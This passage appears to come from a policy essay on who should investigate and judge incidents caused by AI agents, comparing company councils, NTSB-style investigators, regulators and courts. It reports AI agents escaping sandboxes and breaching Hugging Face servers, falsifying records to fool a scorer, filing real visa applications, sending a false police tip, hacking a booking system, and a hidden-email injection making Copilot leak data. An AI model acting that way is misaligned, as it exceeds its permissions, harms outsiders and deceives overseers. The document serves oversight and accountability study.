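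Some of the executives' other answers point to weak spots. Gibson reports that only 37% said their governance was designed to scale as they deployed more agents, and 54% acknowledged gaps in how it covered the AI used by their suppliers and partners. A council at one of those companies might know very little about the model that had failed, even if it knew its own staff well.

### Amazon's outages and the problem of judging oneself

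The main objection to internal councils is that the company is judging itself. In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had several severe outages in one week, one of which kept millions of customers from checking out or reaching their accounts for six hours. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* recounts that internal documents described a "trend of incidents" tied to "Gen-AI assisted changes", meaning software changes that staff had made with the help of AI.

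Amazon gave a narrower explanation, saying that only one incident had directly involved AI tools. It said an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki", and that faulty AI-written code was not the root cause.

Both accounts could be true, since the documents may have covered a longer period or counted cases where AI played only a minor part. But outsiders can't check, because Amazon held the evidence and chose how to explain it. Amazon's explanation also goes no further than the engineer, the person closest to the event. A council with a proper test of responsibility would also ask who had let the wiki go out of date, who had allowed the agent to rely on it, and why one engineer's mistake could do so much damage.

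Amazon responded by adding senior engineer reviews for AI-assisted changes. This was a broad remedy if AI tools had played a direct part in only one incident, and it fits the internal documents better than the public explanation. Still, a six-hour outage might justify tightening the rules after a single case.

Defenders of internal review can cite the same events. The internal documents show that people at Amazon had noticed and recorded a pattern, and the company changed its procedures without an outsider telling it to. On this reading, the weakness was in what Amazon told the public, which it could fix by publishing the internal findings. Amazon also had a strong reason to find the true cause, since it had lost orders and revenue in the outages and a wrong diagnosis would have led to more outages.

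I find this reply persuasive for outages like Amazon's, where the company bears much of the loss.

The case for letting the council decide is weaker when the harm falls on someone outside the company. When one man's agent hacked a booking system to get him into a fitness class, another person lost a place. In a 2024 case that Iyer cites, Air Canada's chatbot had invented a refund policy, and the airline argued that the bot was "a separate legal entity". A Canadian tribunal held the airline liable anyway. Air Canada was defending a lawsuit, not running an inquiry, but a council at the company would have been just as tempted to find that nobody there was responsible. A charter can allow for this by letting the council settle cases where the loss stays inside the company, and requiring it to refer cases where outsiders are seriously harmed to someone the company does not control.

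## The case for investigators who find causes and do not assign blame

If a company should not judge cases in which its agent seriously harmed outsiders, someone else must handle them. One option is an investigator who finds out what went wrong, recommends fixes and lets others decide who was responsible. Supporters argue that people will tell such an investigator things they would not tell a judge, and that a full account of one failure can prevent many more. Aviation investigators have worked this way for decades, and most of the proposals for AI borrow from their approach.

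### How the aviation model works

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents in the United States, along with major accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. The president nominates its five board members, the Senate confirms them for five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The board is independent of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots, certifies aircraft and writes the safety rules. Accidents sometimes show that the FAA approved a bad design, which an investigator inside the FAA would find awkward to report.

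After a major crash, the board sends out specialists who each lead a group on one subject, such as the engines, the weather or the crew's actions. The groups gather facts, which the board later puts in a public file. Its staff then analyse the evidence and draft a report, and the board's members vote on it. The report gives the "probable cause", the board's best judgement of why the accident happened, and lists contributing factors and recommendations.

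The board can subpoena documents and witnesses, but it cannot fine an airline for a crash or write a safety rule, so its influence depends on persuading the bodies that can. In January 2026 it made recommendations to prevent another midair collision like the one that killed 67 people near Washington a year earlier. The following month its chair, Jennifer Homendy, publicly objected that a House bill contained only "watered-down" requirements, according to AM 590 The Answer's *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as 'watered-down'* (2026).

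Federal law also keeps the report containing the board's conclusions about cause out of lawsuits for damages. Lawyers can still use its investigators' factual reports and question the investigators about what they saw, though not about their opinions, so an airline that cooperates may still lose in court.

It is hard to name a cause without seeming to blame someone. After a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo in 2009, killing 50 people, the board found that the probable cause was the captain's "inappropriate response" to a stall warning. It listed the airline's inadequate procedures for flying in icy conditions as a contributing factor. "Inappropriate" implies that the captain failed to meet a standard. But the finding was not an adjudication, because the board did not decide whether he deserved blame, given how the airline had trained him, and the finding carried no penalty. Investigators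 writing a similar report on the Hugging Face breach might list OpenAI's advice of 27 June, when its on-call staff said the test need not stop, as a contributing factor. Those staff would probably feel blamed, even if the investigators said they were not assigning blame.

### The manufacturer helps to investigate

The NTSB cannot employ experts on every aircraft and engine, so under its party system it invites organisations whose staff or products were involved in an accident to join the investigation. These are typically the airline, the manufacturers and the pilots' union, and the FAA takes part by right. The parties' engineers help to collect the facts and see the evidence as it comes in, so a manufacturer that recognises a dangerous fault can start fixing it immediately. Parties may submit their own proposed findings, but they have no part in the staff's analysis or the board members'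 vote. The board does not let lawyers, insurers or claimants represent a party.

The board can punish parties that break its rules. In January 2024, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX in flight. That June, Boeing gave reporters details of the investigation that the board had not released. The board let Boeing remain a party but cut off its access to the information investigators were producing. METR had no comparable power over OpenAI.

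The best-known failure of the party system came after TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island in July 1996, killing all 230 people aboard. The board concluded that fuel vapour in the Boeing 747's centre tank had ignited, most likely because of a short circuit outside the tank. Air-conditioning equipment beneath the tank had heated the fuel, which helped make the vapour flammable. Boeing had studied this kind of heating in 1980, on a military version of the 747, but did not give the study to the board until 1999, nearly three years into the investigation. Boeing said it had not meant to withhold the study, which came from the company's military side.

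Boeing's explanation, if true, shows that a large company can keep an important document from investigators without anyone deciding to hide it. Subpoena power is of limited help here because investigators have to know roughly what to ask for. The RAND Corporation reviewed the party system in *Safety in the Skies* (1999) and warned that the parties' conflicts of interest could threaten the integrity of investigations. It recommended that the board make more use of experts with no stake in the result.

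Someone investigating an AI incident would depend even more on the developer, which holds the model, the training data and most of the records. But agents' records sometimes refer to one another, and METR found from such references that its set of transcripts was incomplete. The TWA investigators had no such references to lead them to the 1980 study.

### What METR wants to find out

On 28 July 2026, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. It had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping a sandbox or fabricating results. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or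 at least closely reviewing the work.

Investigators would establish what the agents did, much as METR later tried to do in its Hugging Face inquiry. They would also ask which safeguards were active and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. To find the origin of the behaviour, they would ask whether particular training runs rewarded it and whether it appeared suddenly. They would then assess whether the developer's planned fix would deal with the cause.

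Investigators need to find out why an agent acted as it did, because the same act can have very different causes. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a harmful act alone does not show that a model is misaligned, meaning that it knowingly works against its developer's intentions. Researchers who have looked into worrying behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. Suppose the furniture retailer's agent had deleted customer records to conceal an earlier mistake, rather than because it confused two people in one household. The transcript might show the same delete command, but better matching rules would not stop the agent from concealing its mistakes.

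METR says that to tell such explanations apart, investigators may need to run the models themselves and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would also need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and permission to search the training data with automated classifiers, which could show how often similar incidents occurred during training. A more thorough inquiry would use ablation tests, in which researchers train a model without part of the data and see whether it behaves differently.

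Some of this is easier than investigating a plane crash, because a team can put a model in the same situation hundreds of times and count how often it misbehaves. But the developer has to keep the model available, which OpenAI did not do after the Hugging Face attack. Ablation is also demanding because it requires retraining at least part of a model, and only the developer is likely to have the data and computing power to do that for its largest models.

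METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early inquiries to establish the basic facts. Its work on Hugging Face was one such narrower inquiry. METR's capacity is growing, since it secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, partly to investigate AI incidents.

METR's questions concern the model far more than the people who ran it. Aviation investigators look further up the organisation. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) cites their Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which starts with the unsafe act and works back through the conditions that encouraged it, the supervision and the decisions of senior management. The same paper sorts the causes of agent incidents into features of the system, the context the agent was working in, and errors in the agent's reasoning. In one example of a contextual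 cause, researchers sent an email with hidden instructions that made Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal sensitive information without the user's knowledge. An investigator who studied only the model's training would miss much of what went wrong, including any decision to let the agent read untrusted email and private files together.

### Incidents that nobody has to report

Investigators cannot examine an incident they never hear about. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, notes that the public learned of the recent break-ins through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, victims and government evaluators. Reporting laws already existed but had not reliably revealed such cases.

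California officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. Under SB 53, a state law, a developer's loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI notified the European Union's authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

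GovAI makes seven recommendations to lawmakers:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is running it.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Pilot safe harbours, which protect those who report early and candidly from some penalties.
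7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and make sure the whole industry learns the lessons.

Two cases from 2026 support the recommendation on testing. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic had told to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, none of which the department processed. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. Neither model was working for a customer, so a law that covered only products in use could have missed both incidents.

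GovAI's recommendation on repairs would go beyond what the NTSB can do. The board can recommend that an airline change its training, but it cannot require the airline to have a plan. A regulator would have to enforce GovAI's recommendation, and a company that expects enforcement may be more guarded with investigators. To address this, the brief suggests giving companies some protection in return for candour, though it proposes only a pilot programme.

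### Proposals for a federal board

Common Dreams quotes two experts who said no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the Hugging Face breach and OpenAI's conduct. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. They called for a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and work with outside groups such as METR.

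Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill in September 2026 to create one. Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, sets out its main terms. The Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations would have its own engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts, and would coordinate with the secretary of commerce. It could also examine weaknesses in the AI supply chain and gaps in federal oversight. Its leadership would be almost a copy of the NTSB's:

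| | NTSB | Markey's proposed board | METR's Hugging Face inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads it | Five members whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, with at most three from one party | The same | Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research |
| What it examines | Civil aviation accidents and major accidents in other transport | Hacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure, and near misses | The questions and dates that OpenAI agreed |
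| Can it compel evidence? | Yes | Yes, it can subpoena witnesses | No |
| Does it assign legal fault? | No | No | No |

The subpoena power would prevent the company from vetoing an inquiry. The limits on what the board may examine are a bigger problem. Hugging Face is a private platform, so on Johnson's description the board could review that breach only by treating the platform as critical infrastructure or by showing that the attack had affected federal systems. The visa applications did reach a federal website, but the model submitted a public form and did not hack anything. OpenAI's agents also breached a statistics portal used by Services Australia, Australia's social services agency, and an American board might have no authority over that case either. The bill would need a broader trigger to cover the incidents that prompted it.

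*Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that lawmakers from both parties proposed the board in November amid a series of technology outages. Lawmakers were also proposing safeguards for the federal government's own AI agents and closer coordination between technology providers and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. The proposed board has a recent precedent in the Cyber Safety Review Board, which President Biden created in 2022 and modeled on the NTSB, according to The Hill's *Torres pushes for cyber security reform after Crowdstrike meltdown*.

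When the NTSB finds a design fault in an aircraft, it can send a recommendation to the FAA, which can ground the aircraft. The United States has no equivalent agency for AI models, so a new board modeled on the NTSB would often make its recommendations to the companies themselves.

### Does fear of blame keep people quiet?

The best-known evidence that people report more mistakes when they are protected from punishment comes from Denmark. Danish air traffic controllers rarely reported their mistakes because they feared punishment and exposure in the press, as the chairman of their association explained on national television in 2000. Parliament changed the law the following year. Controllers now had to report within 72 hours, but the authorities could not punish them for what they reported and had to keep the reports confidential. The protection did not cover accidents, sabotage or negligence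 due to drink or drugs.

Peter Majgaard Nørbjerg, who worked for the Danish air traffic control service, wrote in *The creation of an aviation safety reporting culture in Danish air traffic control* (2003) that controllers filed about 15 reports in the year before the change and more than 900 in the year after. Most of the increase came from kinds of event that controllers had hardly reported before. Reports of aircraft coming too close together, a more consistent category, rose from about 15 to between 40 and 50.

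Even a threefold rise in reports is large, and it's unlikely that flying in Denmark became three times as dangerous in a year. But the law both removed the penalty for admitting a mistake and made it an offence to keep quiet about one, so the totals can't show how much each change contributed. They are better evidence for combining protection with a duty to report than for protection alone.

A Dutch case suggests that prosecution discourages reporting. In December 1998, a Delta Air Lines jet abandoned its take-off at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport because another aircraft was being towed across the runway. Nobody was hurt, but prosecutors later charged three controllers. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, recounts in *Just Culture* (2007) that incident reports from Dutch controllers then fell by about half. This case involved no new duty to report, so fear is a more likely explanation here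 than in Denmark, but the evidence comes from one organisation and one prosecution.

England has extended the idea to medicine. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which gained its legal powers in October 2023, can require people to give evidence but may not assess blame or liability. With few exceptions, the law bars it from disclosing what staff tell its investigators unless the High Court decides that the interests of justice outweigh the harm to future investigations. This protection is strong, but the body's work doesn't yet provide strong evidence that it makes witnesses more open, because the body carries out a small number of national investigations and nobody can readily count what witnesses would otherwise have held back.

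Other medical research suggests that fear of blame explains only part of the silence. Thomas Gallagher and colleagues surveyed 2,637 doctors in *US and Canadian Physicians' Attitudes and Experiences Regarding Disclosing Errors to Patients* (2006). Canadian doctors face a much milder malpractice system, yet their attitudes to admitting errors were similar to American doctors'. The survey concerned what doctors tell patients, which may differ from what they would tell a confidential investigator. Still, if legal risk were the main reason for silence, the two groups would probably differ more.

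The inspector general of the US health department found another explanation for underreporting in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012). Hospital staff had not reported 86% of the harmful events that the reviewers identified. Hospital administrators said that in most of these cases, staff had not thought of the event as something to report. Protecting staff from blame does not lead them to report events they don't recognise as reportable.

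The AI cases look more like the hospitals than like Danish air traffic control. Anthropic took about two months to notice the false police tip, and OpenAI learned only in August that its agents had breached the Australian portal in June. Better monitoring would have shortened both delays, but a promise of leniency would have had little effect. Johnson reports that the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI did not notify him until 10 September, when it sent its findings to a general government inbox. Fear of consequences could explain this, but OpenAI may also have been checking its facts, or may simply have handled the notice badly.

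The aviation evidence is also hard to apply to AI companies. Danish controllers were individuals who feared for their jobs, and the law could largely remove that fear. The people running an AI company also worry about customers, investors and competitors, and no safe harbour can stop customers from leaving. The evidence therefore gives more support for protecting the engineer who tells an investigator about an ignored warning than for protecting the company that ignored it.

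### Safe harbours for companies

However, companies have a legal reason to be cautious about candid reports. Hoefer points out that a candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Investigators need these details to prevent another incident, but a plaintiff or prosecutor would also want them as evidence.

H.R. 9477, a House bill sponsored by Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran and cosponsored by two California Democrats, offers limited protection. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9477*, materials that a developer created only to prepare a report could not be used against it in civil, criminal or administrative cases. The protection would presumably not cover transcripts, alerts and staff messages, which exist whether or not anyone writes a report. For example, a plaintiff could still use an engineer's warning from June, but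 not the analysis the company wrote for the report in August of why managers had ignored it. The NTSB's rule similarly separates facts from conclusions.

The bill departs from the aviation model by letting one official both investigate and impose penalties. The secretary who receives the reports could also issue subpoenas and, after a hearing, impose penalties of up to $2 million per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately. A developer's lawyers would probably read every report with those penalties in mind.

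Aviation learned to separate collecting safety reports from punishing pilots. The FAA launched a confidential reporting programme in 1975, but pilots had reason to be wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA took over collecting the reports a year later, and it removes names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports within ten days can avoid a penalty if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident, and the pilot has had a clean record for the previous five years. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule.

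In *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) proposed a voluntary national hub for AI incident reports, modelled on this programme. They suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) run it, because NIST sets standards but does not enforce rules. Contributors could reveal their identity only to the hub's staff, and employees who reported credible threats would be protected from retaliation. Companies that shared reports of their own incidents would get earlier or fuller access to everyone else's reports. Croxton and colleagues estimated that the hub would cost $10–25 million a year.

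A hub like this would suit near misses, where nobody has been hurt and the main purpose is to learn. It would be less suitable for a breach of another company's servers, because that company would have a claim to more than the lessons learned. The pilots' programme excludes accidents for the same reason.

### What the injured are owed

People who have been harmed often want to know whether someone did wrong, and a list of contributing factors may not tell them. In England, the charity Action against Medical Accidents opposed keeping investigators' evidence confidential because patients and families could lose access to information about their own care. The health ombudsman, who rules on individual complaints, objected that the law would deny his office access to the evidence unless the High Court allowed it. The ombudsman's objection is more serious for designers of an AI council, because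 an investigator who protects witnesses could leave a later adjudicator unable to reach a sound decision.

Defenders of the aviation model can reply that the NTSB leaves blame to others because courts and regulators can assign it. Families sue the airline, and the FAA can act against a pilot's licence. This is a good reply where those institutions work, but it is weaker for AI agents, because victims may struggle to prove negligence and may not even know whose agent harmed them.

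"Just culture" is an attempt to keep people candid without excusing everything. A 2014 European aviation regulation defines it as a culture that does not punish staff for decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. David Marx's *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"* (2001) developed the idea for hospitals. In the version many hospitals adopted, managers console someone who made an honest slip, coach someone who drifted into a risky habit without seeing the danger, and punish someone who consciously took a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

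The furniture retailer's operations manager is hard to place on this scale. The manager broke a company rule on purpose, but that doesn't prove recklessness. If other managers routinely gave agents full access and nothing had gone wrong, coaching might be the right response, along with questions for the leaders who had tolerated the habit. If the developer's warning about matching errors had reached the manager that week, punishment would be easier to defend.

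Safety specialists also use a substitution test, which James Reason describes in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). The reviewer asks whether a colleague with the same training and information would probably have done the same. If OpenAI's other on-call responders would also have let the test continue on 27 June, punishing the people who happened to be on duty would achieve little. Reviewers would then turn to whoever wrote the responders' instructions and decided what to tell them about the agents.

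The scale works less well for the company itself. A controller can make an honest slip in a few seconds, but several people usually have time to consider a company's decision to run thousands of agents without a monitor. A council that follows just culture could protect all the staff who spoke openly about that decision and still find that the company had taken an unjustifiable risk.

Just culture requires someone to decide whether a person made an honest error or acted recklessly. Dekker argues that people spend too much time on where to draw that line and too little on who gets to draw it. An employer may draw it so that the blame falls on junior staff, and a prosecutor may call a mistake reckless because the outcome was terrible. Aviation investigators helped to popularise just culture, but the NTSB does not make this decision itself. It can hand its factual record to the FAA and the courts,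 whereas an AI investigator on the same model would often have no body with the expertise to judge the case.

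## The case for an outside body that rules on responsibility

Those who want an outside body to rule on responsibility point out that an inquiry can explain what caused an incident without deciding who should answer for it. Hugging Face had to shut out agents that had run code on 41 of its servers. Two long reports have since explained how the agents got in, but neither settles whether OpenAI should pay for the clean-up. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state Attorney General's office objected in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from the company's "unsafe experiments".

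Without a ruling, companies also lose little by being careless. Monitoring costs money and slows tests down, and OpenAI was not running its monitor on the tests that led to the breach. If a company loses nothing by skipping monitoring, a competitor that pays for it is at a disadvantage. A ruling that OpenAI should have been monitoring would change this, and other companies could learn from its reasons what they should do.

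A ruling can also clear people. No one has ruled on whether the staff on call on 27 June were at fault for letting the test continue, so anyone who reads the timeline can still suspect them.

Witnesses may say less to a body that can punish them, so an adjudicator may have poorer evidence than an investigator. People who accept this drawback can still disagree about whether a standing panel, a regulator or a court should give the ruling.

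### Meta's Oversight Board as a model for a panel

The best-known standing panel at a technology company is Meta's Oversight Board, which has heard cases since October 2020. It rules on whether Meta was right to remove a particular Facebook or Instagram post or leave it up.

An irrevocable trust, not Meta, pays the members of Meta's Oversight Board and their staff. Meta put $130 million into the trust in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022. Meta chose the four original co-chairs, who helped it choose the other founding members. The board now picks its own candidates and the trustees appoint them, for up to three terms of three years. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for how the member votes.

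A user who has lost an appeal inside Meta can take the case to the board, and Meta can refer cases too. The board chooses which to hear. A panel of five, including at least one member from the region concerned, reads statements from the user and the company and can consult outside experts. The panel drafts a decision, which a majority of the whole board must approve. The board normally has 90 days to decide a case, and it can decide urgent cases within 30.

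The board's decision on a post binds Meta, which must carry it out within seven days unless that would break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies, but Meta only has to reply publicly within 60 days. In 2023, for example, the board ruled that Meta should take down a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence, and recommended suspending his accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend the accounts.

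The Oversight Board reports that Meta had carried out or started work on about three quarters of the more than 300 recommendations the board had made by 2025. That is a respectable record for advice that a company is free to ignore. But the count combines finished and unfinished changes, and a company can accept many small recommendations while refusing the few it would find most burdensome.

The board's main weakness as a model is that it cannot compel evidence. When the board reviewed Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump in 2021, it asked the company 46 questions, and Facebook declined to answer seven. Later that year, the board learned from leaked documents that a programme called cross-check had given millions of prominent accounts special treatment. Facebook had told the board that the programme affected only a small number of decisions, and the board concluded that the company had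 not been "fully forthcoming".

Critics also object that Meta wrote the board's remit. The charter lets the board judge individual posts but not the ranking software that determines how many people see them, and nobody can amend the charter without Meta's agreement. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board later criticised the company for acting hastily, but it had no power to stop the changes.

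This criticism resembles the complaint about METR's inquiry, where OpenAI agreed the questions and set the dates. A standing panel has one clear advantage, because the company has to agree to the rules before it knows what its agents will do. OpenAI could hardly have excluded the restart of 7 July from a remit written in 2025, but it could have excluded all internal tests, which would also have kept the restart out.

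### What a panel for AI agents would need

For an AI panel, the equivalent of a binding decision on a post might be a ruling on whether an agent or a test may restart. That power would have mattered at OpenAI in early July if the panel could have acted within hours rather than 90 days.

The Oversight Board cannot award money, so a panel with the same powers could not order anyone to reimburse Hugging Face's costs. Commercial arbitration could solve this problem. Companies often agree in advance to let a private arbitrator settle their disputes, and courts will enforce the award. An AI developer could make a standing offer to arbitrate with anyone its agents harm, including those it has no contract with. A developer probably wouldn't make such an offer without pressure from insurers or lawmakers.

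The panel would also need different members from the Oversight Board's, who are mostly lawyers, academics, journalists and former politicians. They can read a disputed post in a minute, but the evidence in an agent case can run to millions of words, and the panel's members would need their own engineers to explain it.

A panel would also have to choose its cases carefully. The Oversight Board received about 1.3 million appeals in 2022 and published only about a dozen decisions. It relies on each decision to guide thousands of similar ones inside Meta, which works if the company applies the reasoning honestly.

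### The EU AI Office's inquiry

A regulator does not need the company's consent. The European Union's AI Office, which enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, gained its formal powers on 2 August 2026, three weeks after the Hugging Face breach. It can demand documents, evaluate models and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, though The Next Web reported that the unit responsible had only 36 people. Refusing a request or giving a misleading answer can bring a separate fine, the lawyer Elisabetta Righini told The Next Web.

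OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office. Both OpenAI and Anthropic, whose model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, voluntarily gave the office documents. The office judged them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, adds that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, has confirmed such requests without naming the companies. The requests cover external evaluation, how developers monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

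Those questions go further than METR's terms, which left out OpenAI's safeguards.

The inquiry has also exposed doubts about what the law covers. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report any "serious incident" without undue delay. It defines the term by four kinds of harm:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
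- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Fischer and Presta (2026) say in *AI Goes Off Script* that this definition arguably leaves out the Hugging Face attack. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report this breach, but that the reporting duty may not cover similar breaches in future.

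The agents downloaded four private code repositories. Whether that harmed Hugging Face's property is debatable, because copying code leaves the original in place, and a company that prefers not to report can argue in good faith that it caused no such harm. OpenAI has already treated two incidents differently. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a later security incident known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company.

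OpenAI may also have a broader defence, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Constantin reports that lawyers think this exemption covers the labs' tests. The argument is weaker for the few agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, than for those on the unreleased research model. The exemption also does not cover testing "in real world conditions". OpenAI meant to test in a sandbox, so a court would have to decide whether a test becomes a real-world test when the agents escape.

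If the AI Office overcomes these objections, it could find that OpenAI failed to assess and reduce the risks of its models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber offence among the risks that developers must address. Such a finding would hold the company responsible, but any fine would go to public funds, and Hugging Face would have to seek compensation elsewhere.

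### When American companies must report

A regulator that relies on reports also needs a threshold low enough to bring in the cases that matter. No federal law clearly requires American companies to report an agent's breakout, Fischer and Presta write, so the duty comes mainly from the states:

| State law | In force | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | 15 days for a "critical safety incident"; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
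| New York, RAISE Act | From the start of 2027 | 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | 72 hours |

New York and Illinois set a shorter deadline than California but use essentially the same definition. By the end of November 2026, no breakout had clearly met that definition.

SB 53 covers a loss of control that kills or injures someone. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. METR found that some of OpenAI's agents had falsified their own records to fool an automated scorer, which looks like this kind of deception. But the deception must also show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which the law defines as a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. A company's own staff judge this first, and they have an incentive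 to conclude that the risk was lower.

Lowering the threshold would bring in far more reports, and the leading laboratories already have too many security incidents for any outside body to study closely. A regulator could ask for a short notice of every breakout that reached someone else's computers and open a case on only a few, since reporting an incident takes much less work than judging it.

### Senator Warner's boards

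US Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* in July. It would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The heads of five government bodies, including the National Security Agency and the Treasury, would each choose at least one member, and the commerce secretary would add outside experts, some of them from AI developers.

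The bill would require board members to disclose their financial ties publicly and bar them from voting on or discussing any matter that would directly and materially benefit them or their employer. The board would remove anyone who broke these rules. It would work out how to test for dangerous abilities and write best practices, but it would not judge incidents. A separate system at the institute would collect voluntary incident reports from companies.

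Warner later proposed an AI Safety Board. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, blocked the proposal and said he preferred "independent judges". He could have meant the courts or private experts independent of the government. Either way, the objection has some merit against the membership rules in Warner's July bill, because officials who answer to the president would make every appointment. A president friendly or hostile to an AI company could influence who judged it.

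Congress could deal with much of this by giving members fixed terms and limiting each party's share of the seats, as it did for the National Transportation Safety Board. The president also nominates federal judges, who are independent mainly because the president cannot remove them.

### What a claimant has to prove

Normally, only a court can order a company to pay a stranger who never agreed to arbitration. How much the claimant has to prove depends on their relationship with the company. The furniture retailer's customers have the easiest case, because they can rely on their contracts without showing that anyone was careless, or even that an agent was involved.

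A stranger usually has to sue for negligence. In the United States, that means proving that the company owed the claimant a duty of care, fell short of what a reasonable company would have done, and thereby caused a loss the law recognises. Causation would be fairly easy for Hugging Face to show. The main dispute would be whether a reasonable company would have stopped the test on 27 June, or restarted it on 7 July. The loss could also be a problem, because negligence claimants in California and many other states usually cannot recover financial losses unless they also suffered injury or property damage.

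Claimants therefore often add product liability, under which a manufacturer that took care can still be liable for a defective product. The *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), published by Tech Justice Law, pleads both strict liability and negligence, each for defective design and for failure to warn. That suit does not concern an escaped agent, and its approach would be hard to apply to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI never sold the research model, so its lawyers would deny that the model was a product.

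A new EU directive will soon make it easier for European consumers to prove their claims. It treats software as a product and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. If a company refuses to disclose evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court must presume that the product was defective. This deals with one of the worst problems in agent cases, which is that the defendant holds the transcripts. The court can also presume a defect when the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult. But only individuals can claim under the directive, so it would not help a company like Hugging Face.

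### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The best-known ruling about a company's chatbot concerned less than C$1,000. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. This was wrong, because the airline did not give the reduction for trips already taken. Moffatt flew and then applied, but the airline refused.

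The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided the case in February 2024 as one of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it carelessly gave misleading information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money. The airline pointed out that the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal replied that customers had no reason to know that one part of the website was more accurate than another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

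Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this amounted to treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity", a phrase that later accounts often attribute to the airline. The tribunal called the argument "a remarkable submission" and held the company responsible for everything on its website.

Moffatt's screenshot was enough for the tribunal to rule without knowing why the chatbot got the policy wrong. Air Canada gave it no information about how the chatbot worked. Adjudicators in simple cases may therefore need much less technical knowledge than the Hugging Face breach suggests.

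The ruling does not bind other courts, and it does not address whether a chatbot's developer should share the cost. It also depends on the customer having relied on what the company said. The person who lost a place in a fitness class to someone else's agent had not relied on anything the agent said, so would need a different legal argument.

American courts have produced few firm answers since. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to sue the chatbot company Character Technologies over her son's death, and treated its app as a product for claims about its design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Settlements like this may compensate a family, but they give later courts no ruling on who was at fault.

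### Computer crime law and intent

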